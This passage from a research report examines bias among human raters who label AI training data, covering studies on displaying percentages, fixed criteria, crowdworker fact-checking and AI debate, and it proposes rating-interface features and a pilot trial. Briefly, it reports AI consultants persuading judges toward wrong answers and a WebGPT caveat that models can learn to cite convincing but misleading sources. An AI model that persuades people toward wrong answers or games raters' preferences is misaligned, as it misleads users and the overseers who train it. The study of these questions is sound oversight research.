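The main analysis compared people who scored well above average with people who scored well below average on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for tradition, conservative values and strong authority. The researchers expected high scorers to welcome evidence that prayer rooms increase extremism, and low scorers to welcome evidence that they reduce it. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly. The figures after the explanation are derived from the averages in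 the paper.

| | Before explanation | After explanation | Before percentages | After percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, congenial | 53.7 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| High scorers, uncongenial | 30.6 | 47.2 | 31.1 | 62.2 |
| Low scorers, congenial | 70.5 | 75.0 | 65.8 | 86.8 |
| Low scorers, uncongenial | 52.3 | 61.4 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| Average advantage of congenial results | 20.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 7.6 |

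Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the percentages reduced the bias substantially and the explanation only slightly. They suspect that many people skipped the text because reading it took too much effort. This is plausible, since both groups received the percentages and differed mainly in how hard they had to look for them.

The explanation removed about 9 points of the bias, nearly half of it, and the percentages removed about 18. Only the second reduction was statistically significant, but each figure in the table comes from roughly 40 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two experiments. The explanation may well have been about as effective as the percentages.

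Neither experiment had a group that answered twice without help, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The experiments may also have underestimated the benefit, because people might have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent.

### Removing the motive or the difficulty

The percentages could have worked for two reasons. People may have been saving effort by using their politics to guess what a confusing table probably showed, and the percentages removed the need to guess. Or they may still have wanted a particular answer but no longer had a respectable way to reach it from the table. Gustafsson and colleagues favour the effort explanation, but acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs.

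Whether people misread data to save effort or because they want a particular answer affects what they do once the figures are clear. A gun-control supporter who sees 74.8 percent printed beside 83.6 percent can hardly deny which is larger. If she was only saving effort, this solves the problem. If she wanted the ban to work, she can still object that cities may have passed bans because crime was already getting worse. That is a good objection, but she might not have raised it if the percentages had been reversed. Khanna and Sood found that people paid to report unwelcome figures correctly then became more biased in judging the figures' credibility, which suggests that people do raise such objections selectively.

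Other simplifications have had uneven results. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and others that made the difference between the counts more obvious. People gave more correct answers, but the bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because they still had to work out the proportions. In another experiment, Dieckmann and others gave people a forecast that a gun law would prevent between 500 and 9,000 assaults. People tended to think the end of the range that suited their views was more likely, but this tendency was much weaker when a graph showed that the middle was most likely.

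In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) replaced the table with two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities. They shaded each line to show the share of cities where crime rose or fell, so the group with more cities no longer looked more impressive. Among 1,000 American adults, accuracy was 75 percent higher with the lines than with the table. Since about half of all answers were correct, this implies accuracy of roughly 64 percent with the lines and 36 percent with the table.

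This improvement did not depend on whether the data suited people's politics. An aid that helps equally with welcome and unwelcome results raises accuracy on both but leaves the gap between the two unchanged. The gap has to close only as accuracy approaches 100 percent, when there are almost no errors left to be biased. A clear display can therefore largely prevent people from misreading a table, but it doesn't help a rater decide whether ten pairs of states are enough.

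### Criteria fixed in advance

Committing to a standard before seeing the case is meant to stop people from adjusting it to suit the result. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested this idea on hiring. Their participants favoured men for a stereotypically male job and women for a stereotypically female one. They changed their view of what the job required to match their preferred applicant's qualifications, rather than describing the male and female applicants as having different strengths.

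Someone hiring a police chief might think a degree essential when the male applicant has one and unimportant when only the female applicant does. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination and were not just an excuse for it afterwards.

In the death-penalty case, a rater would decide how many pairs of states a good study needs, and how closely they must match, before learning the study's result. She could still read the result afterwards, but would find it hard to justify a low score for an unwelcome study that met her own standard. Celniker's participants made the whole judgment in advance, rating the methods without knowing the result.

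The commitment is more useful when the criteria are specific. Requiring "at least ten matched pairs" limits motivated judgement more than requiring "an adequate sample", which leaves as much room for it as having no criterion. Criteria can also be biased from the start. A rater who knows that comparisons between neighbouring states usually contradict her view could sincerely decide that such comparisons are worthless.

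Uhlmann and Cohen's result concerns job applicants, and no successful direct replication of the commitment step appears to have been published. Researchers could easily test the step with evidence by asking half the participants for their criteria before showing them the two death-penalty studies and asking the other half afterwards. They would also need to check whether the criteria were any good, because a rater can apply a poor standard consistently.

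## Which interventions could be built into rating instructions and interfaces

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, but raters work through items for weeks, under instructions that already tell them how to treat sources. Any intervention a developer adds has to fit those instructions, and some published instructions make motivated evaluation easier.

### What developers have told raters about sources

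In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-3 language model to search the web and answer questions with quoted references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending about ten minutes on each pair. A contractor read the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of its references, and marked how well each claim was supported. The contractor then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on points such as coherence, and chose the more useful one overall.

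Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. They did not ask contractors to check facts independently, which they considered difficult and subjective. But judging whether a reference is reliable is also subjective, and they did not expect everyone to agree with their rules for doing so. They also warned that the procedure rewards a model for citing whatever references raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the wider evidence. If raters are more convinced by studies whose conclusions they like, the model will learn to cite those studies.

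For most of the project, contractors could skip every step except the overall choice on 90 percent of comparisons. OpenAI trained its reward model only on the overall choice, after finding that some of the other answers did not significantly improve the model's predictions. Fairer trustworthiness ratings would therefore have affected the system only if they changed which answer the contractor preferred.

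Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, or roughly 2,800 tasks each. When so few people supply so much of the data, their biases may not cancel out.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters judged whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. DeepMind told them to mark an answer as unsupported "if you happen to know the answer is false".

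That rule catches simple factual errors, but a rater who follows it on a contested question has to rely on her existing belief. Suppose an answer states that one study found more murders in death-penalty states, and quotes the study accurately. A rater who is sure that executions deter murder might mark the answer as unsupported, even though the quotation supports the claim.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem with a protocol called Attributable to Identified Sources. An annotator first decides whether she can understand a statement in its context. If she can, she checks whether it would be reasonable to put "according to the source" in front of it. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, she can accept that,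 according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out.

Because the protocol leaves source quality to a separate measure, it is the best of these three models for checking support. Raters still need a way to judge quality.

More recent guidance covers quality in more detail. TREC DRAGUN, a 2025 evaluation of tools that help readers judge news articles, advises assessors to consider why a publisher might take a certain position, such as when an oil company publishes an article about climate change. It also advises them to check that the evidence is genuine, in context and correctly interpreted. Another assessor can repeat the checks on evidence, but questions about motive are easier to apply selectively. An assessor may think of the oil company's interests but not those of an environmental charity.

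A developer could instead give raters ready-made ratings of sources. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news websites, announced a browser extension that shows its trust scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A rater can't adjust such a score to suit a conclusion. But a website's score is a poor guide to the quality of a particular study, and raters might infer from the scores which outlets their employer prefers.

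Developers also influence ratings by choosing which raters to keep. DeepMind used training data only from raters who agreed with its researchers on at least 85 percent of preferences in a test set. In a hypothetical test where 10 percent of the items are politically contested, two raters each agree with the researchers on 93 percent of the other items. The rater who shares the researchers' politics also agrees on 93 percent of the contested items and passes. The other rater disagrees on all the contested items, scores about 84 percent (0.9 × 93), and fails. Developers should leave contested items out of such tests unless the items have answers that don't depend on politics.

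### Bias among crowdworkers

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, studied work similar to that of raters. In their preregistered study, 302 American crowdworkers judged the truth of statements by American and Australian politicians, which professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The workers overestimated the statements' truth by an average of 0.33 on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true).

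The more workers liked a speaker, the more they overestimated the truth of the speaker's statements (a correlation of 0.25). This might be bias, but people may also like politicians whom they have good reason to think honest. There was no reliable evidence that workers favoured statements from their own party. More confident workers made larger errors, which is a reason not to give their scores extra weight automatically.

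The study also showed that a longer task can drive workers away. Of the 2,742 people who began, 75 percent abandoned it, nearly all by the time they reached the first statement. The abandonment rate was 18 percent higher than in an earlier version without two of the opening questionnaires. Regular raters have more reason to stay than people earning $2 for one task, but a long exercise at the start of each shift would still be hard to justify.

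To find out whether workers' opinions affect their labels, a developer needs to know both. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju's *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* compared workers' opinions on specific topics with the labels they gave in a bias-detection task. Their later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), also addressed how to reduce such bias. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists 12 things to consider when designing crowdsourcing tasks, out of concern that such biases go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

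### AI debate before judges with different beliefs

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They answered before and after taking part in three rounds of debate or consultancy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

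| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

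Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so the small gap between them hardly changed. This doesn't show whether debate made them less biased. Two groups can be equally accurate while making opposite mistakes, for example if one accepts too many claims in favour of masks and the other too few. A researcher would need to compare each group's errors on claims that fit its views and claims that don't.

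In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49 percent of them. A developer that shows raters one persuasive model-written objection could therefore do considerable harm when the objection is wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 507 participants, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). But the debate group started ten points lower. The percentages also imply that the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

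The experiment used topics that few people know much about. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed probably doesn't care much whether they did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about correcting ignorance than about correcting motivated evaluation.

It also tested ways of combining judgments. Taking a majority vote among people who had read the debate separately raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When people discussed their answers after a debate, accuracy did not improve (63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after). These results favour collecting raters' scores independently, although a vote can't remove a bias that most raters share.

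In this experiment, judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. In the crowdworker study, however, confident people made larger errors, so a developer should check whether confidence predicts accuracy among its own raters before weighting their votes by confidence.

### Comparing the interventions

The table compares the interventions on the questions that matter to an employer. Researchers have tested few of them on working raters, so most entries are judgments based on the earlier experiments. The times are rough estimates unless a study measured them.

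| Intervention | Fit with rating sources | After hundreds of items | Extra time per use | How raters could game it | Push towards employer's presumed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal question | Good for quality scores | May become automatic | 15 seconds | Always repeat the same score | Low if used for all conclusions |
| Method check before the result | Good where staff can hide the result | Likely to keep working | 40 seconds | Give every method a middling score | Low |
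| Percentages beside counts | Good for figures only | Likely to keep working | Almost none | Little scope | Very low |
| Written reason for an unnamed reviewer | Good | Depends on real reviews | 45 seconds | Reuse phrases or ask a chatbot | Moderate |
| Accuracy prompt | Weak when the task already asks about quality | Likely to fade | A few seconds | Ignore it | Low |
| Payment for accuracy | Good only with a sound answer key | Likely to keep working | Little | Guess what the key contains | High for quality scores |
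| Self-affirmation | Poor | Impractical to repeat | 10 to 15 minutes | Write anything | Low |
| Imagining an opponent | Poor | Unknown | 1 to 2 minutes | Invent a weak opponent | Low to moderate |
| One model-written counterargument | Risky when it is wrong | Unknown | 30 to 60 seconds | Skip it | High if the model leans one way |
| AI debate | Suitable for a few disputed items | Tiring | About 11 minutes | Agree with the stronger writer | Depends on the models |

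The case for self-affirmation is the weakest, because the later experiments found little benefit and a rater can't spend ten minutes writing about friendship before each contested item. Imagining what an opponent would think is quicker, but people are bad at predicting others' opinions. Accuracy prompts are brief enough to include when raters compare two complete answers, but probably not worth adding when they score a source.

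Payment could work for checking whether a source supports a claim, if the developer also monitors the quality scores in case the bias shifts to them. AI debate takes too long for routine use but might suit items on which raters repeatedly disagree. A developer could plausibly test the other four features on ordinary contested items.

### Four features in usable form

The reversal question should ask for a number, because a quick "yes, I'd have scored it the same" tells the developer little. The rater enters a provisional score and then sees:

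> Suppose the researchers had used the same method and found the opposite. What score would you have given the study?

The interface then shows the two scores side by side, and the rater can change the first or explain the difference. The question should follow both welcome and unwelcome results, and staff should not tell the rater which score to change.

The rater does the method check before seeing the answer or the study's result. She reads a short description of what the researchers compared, how many cases they had, and what else might explain a difference. She then scores how well the method could answer the question. Staff can test the description by asking other people to guess the result from it. If they guess correctly more often than chance, the wording probably gives the result away. The check won't work for studies whose results the rater already knows, so those need the reversal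 question.

Adding percentages requires only a small change to the display. In the table of cities with and without a handgun ban, for example, "74.8%" would appear beside "223 of 298". The counts should stay visible because 75 percent of four cities is much weaker evidence than 75 percent of 400. Software can calculate the percentages, but staff need to check that it uses the right total, since a wrong percentage would mislead every rater.

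For the written reason, the rater completes a sentence about the method before she enters any score, because people who have already committed themselves tend to defend their position. The instruction could read:

> Name one strength or weakness of the method that matters to your score. A reviewer may read your reason. You and the reviewer won't know each other's views.

Reviewers should come from a politically mixed group and judge whether the reason a rater gives for a score is relevant and consistent, not whether they like the conclusion. They have to read some of the reasons, or raters will learn that nobody does. If reviewers read 5 percent of them and a rater writes 40 a week, she has an 87 percent chance of at least one review that week (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Her pay shouldn't depend on matching the reviewer's score.

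All of these except the percentages need a rule for choosing items. A developer could list contested topics in advance, so that the choice doesn't depend on the answer's conclusion. But if the extra questions appear only on political items, they could remind raters of their political identity. Adding them to some items on other topics, such as diet or software, would make them a less obvious signal that an item is political.

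### One item from start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether the death penalty reduces murder, and an AI system answers:

> The death penalty does not reduce murder. One study compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of them.

The rater supports the death penalty. Before she sees this answer, she reads a description of the study with the direction of the result removed:

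> Researchers compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, matched on urbanisation. One state in each pair had the death penalty. Critics said that other pairs might give a different result. The researchers tested ten more, and the overall result was in the same direction. If each pair were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided across all 20 pairs would occur about 4 percent of the time.

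The 4 percent figure comes from the two sets together, in which 15 of 20 pairs pointed the same way. For the first set alone, in which eight of ten did, the figure would be 11 percent. Both figures count lopsided results in either direction, so they don't show which states had more murders.

The rater writes, "The second set makes chance less likely, but matching on urbanisation leaves out poverty and policing." She gives the method 4 out of 7, and the software saves her reason and score.

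Next she sees the result and the AI system's answer. The display shows 8 of 10 pairs (80%) for the first set, 7 of 10 (70%) for the second and 15 of 20 (75%) in total. Percentages add little here because the two sets are the same size, but they would help with the table of cities. Now that she knows the result, she wants to lower the quality score to 2 because ten pairs seem too few.

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty gives a study's method a 4, then wants to lower the score to 2 after reading that the death-penalty states had more murders. Before she can confirm the 2, she has to enter the score she would have given if those states had had *fewer* murders in the same 15 pairs. She enters 4. Seeing the 2 and the 4 side by side, she notices that she already knew how many pairs there were when she first gave the method a 4, and she restores that score. An opponent of the death penalty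 who wanted to raise the score from 4 to 6 would face the same question.

The rater may also know of better studies that found the opposite. She can record this under a separate question about how likely the conclusion is to be true, given everything she knows, so the developer gets that information separately from her score for the method.

She then checks each sentence of the answer by putting "according to the study" in front of it. The sentence about the ten pairs passes, but the opening sentence fails because the study compared a limited set of states and couldn't rule out other differences between them. She can mark it as too strong regardless of which conclusion she prefers.

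Finally, the rater compares the answer with a second one. Her method score and support checks stay on the screen while she chooses, because the choice may be all that the developer uses for training. If her choice conflicts with her checks, she explains why. For example, the second answer may have better evidence but not address the user's question.

### What the extra steps would cost

If a rater spends an average of 90 seconds on an item, and a developer adds a 15-second question to one item in five, the average rises by 3 seconds:

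$$0.2 \times 15 = 3 \text{ seconds}, \qquad \frac{3}{90} = 3.3\%$$

The table applies the same calculation to other features, using the times from the comparison above.

| Added to one item in five | Extra time on that item | Average added to every item | Increase on 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal question | 15 s | 3 s | 3.3% |
| Method check | 40 s | 8 s | 8.9% |
| Written reason | 45 s | 9 s | 10% |
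| All three | 100 s | 20 s | 22% |
| AI debate | 660 s | 132 s | 147% |

For 100,000 items, the reversal question would take about 83 extra hours and all three features about 556. Reviewers would add another 1.2 seconds per item on average if they spent two minutes on each of the 5 percent of reasons they read. If a comparison takes ten minutes, as OpenAI reported, the reversal question would add only 0.5 percent to the rating time.

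A developer could save time by using debate on far fewer items. Using it on one item in a hundred would add 6.6 seconds, or 7.3 percent, to the average time per item.

These figures apply only if the developer allows the extra time. If it keeps the old deadline or pays a fixed amount per item, raters may take time from reading the source to answer the new questions. A feature that seemed useful in an unhurried test could then make ratings worse.

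### A pilot with working raters

A developer could test whether the features work by randomly assigning raters to five groups. Three groups would each use one of the features that require an answer, and a fourth would use all three. The fifth, a control group, would answer an unrelated question that takes about 15 seconds, such as whether the answer is too long, to test whether merely slowing people down has an effect. Within every group, software could randomly add percentages to half of the items with figures.

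The developer would mix the test items into ordinary work:

| Item | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched studies with opposite conclusions | The 20 pairs of states, with more or fewer murders under the death penalty | Bias |
| Strong and weak versions of a study | Twenty matched pairs compared with two unmatched ones | Whether raters still recognise quality |
| Known answers | A table that clearly shows which group had the higher percentage | Accuracy |
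| Uncontested items | A study of two ways to store bread | Unwanted effects on other work |

Each rater would see only one version of a matched study, so she couldn't copy her score from the other version. Across all raters, each version would appear equally often, and the topics would include some where conservatives prefer the result and some where liberals do. The known answers would also be split between welcome and unwelcome results.

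The developer needs to know the raters' opinions to tell which results they would welcome. An outside researcher could collect these in a short voluntary survey a few weeks before the test, and keep them from anyone who decides on contracts. Asking just before the test would remind people of their politics, and a long questionnaire might make them leave.

The number of raters matters as much as the number of ratings. Suppose each rater judges 12 congenial and 12 uncongenial studies, the average bias is half a standard deviation, and an intervention halves it. If bias varies between raters by half a standard deviation, and each rater's scores vary by 0.8 standard deviations around her average for each type of study, each group needs about 90 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Five groups would need 450, plus extra to cover dropouts.

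WebGPT's pool of 56 contractors would be too small for such a trial. If they were split between one intervention and a control group, the trial would reliably detect an effect only if the intervention reduced the bias by at least about 0.45 standard deviations, which is nearly all of it. A smaller developer would do better to join a shared trial than to run a weak one of its own.

The same raters should judge new test items after four to six weeks of ordinary work with the feature on. Comparing both rounds with the control group would show whether the benefit lasted with repeated use. The developer could then turn the feature off for a week to see whether the old bias returns or raters have learned to apply the check themselves.

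The main result would be the bias index, reported with each side's average ratings. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty both move towards the same conclusion, they may be guessing what the employer wants. At the end, the outside researcher could ask raters which conclusions they think the company prefers, and check whether their scores moved towards those conclusions.

The developer should also train a small reward model on each group's judgments and test it on pairs of answers that are identical except that they report opposite results from equally good studies. Ideally, the model would give both answers the same score. The test would show whether fairer ratings of sources had affected the overall choices used for training.

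Before the pilot, the developer should decide what counts as success. One reasonable rule is to keep a feature only if it still reduces bias at the second test, raters remain as accurate on the known answers, and they still score strong studies well above weak ones.
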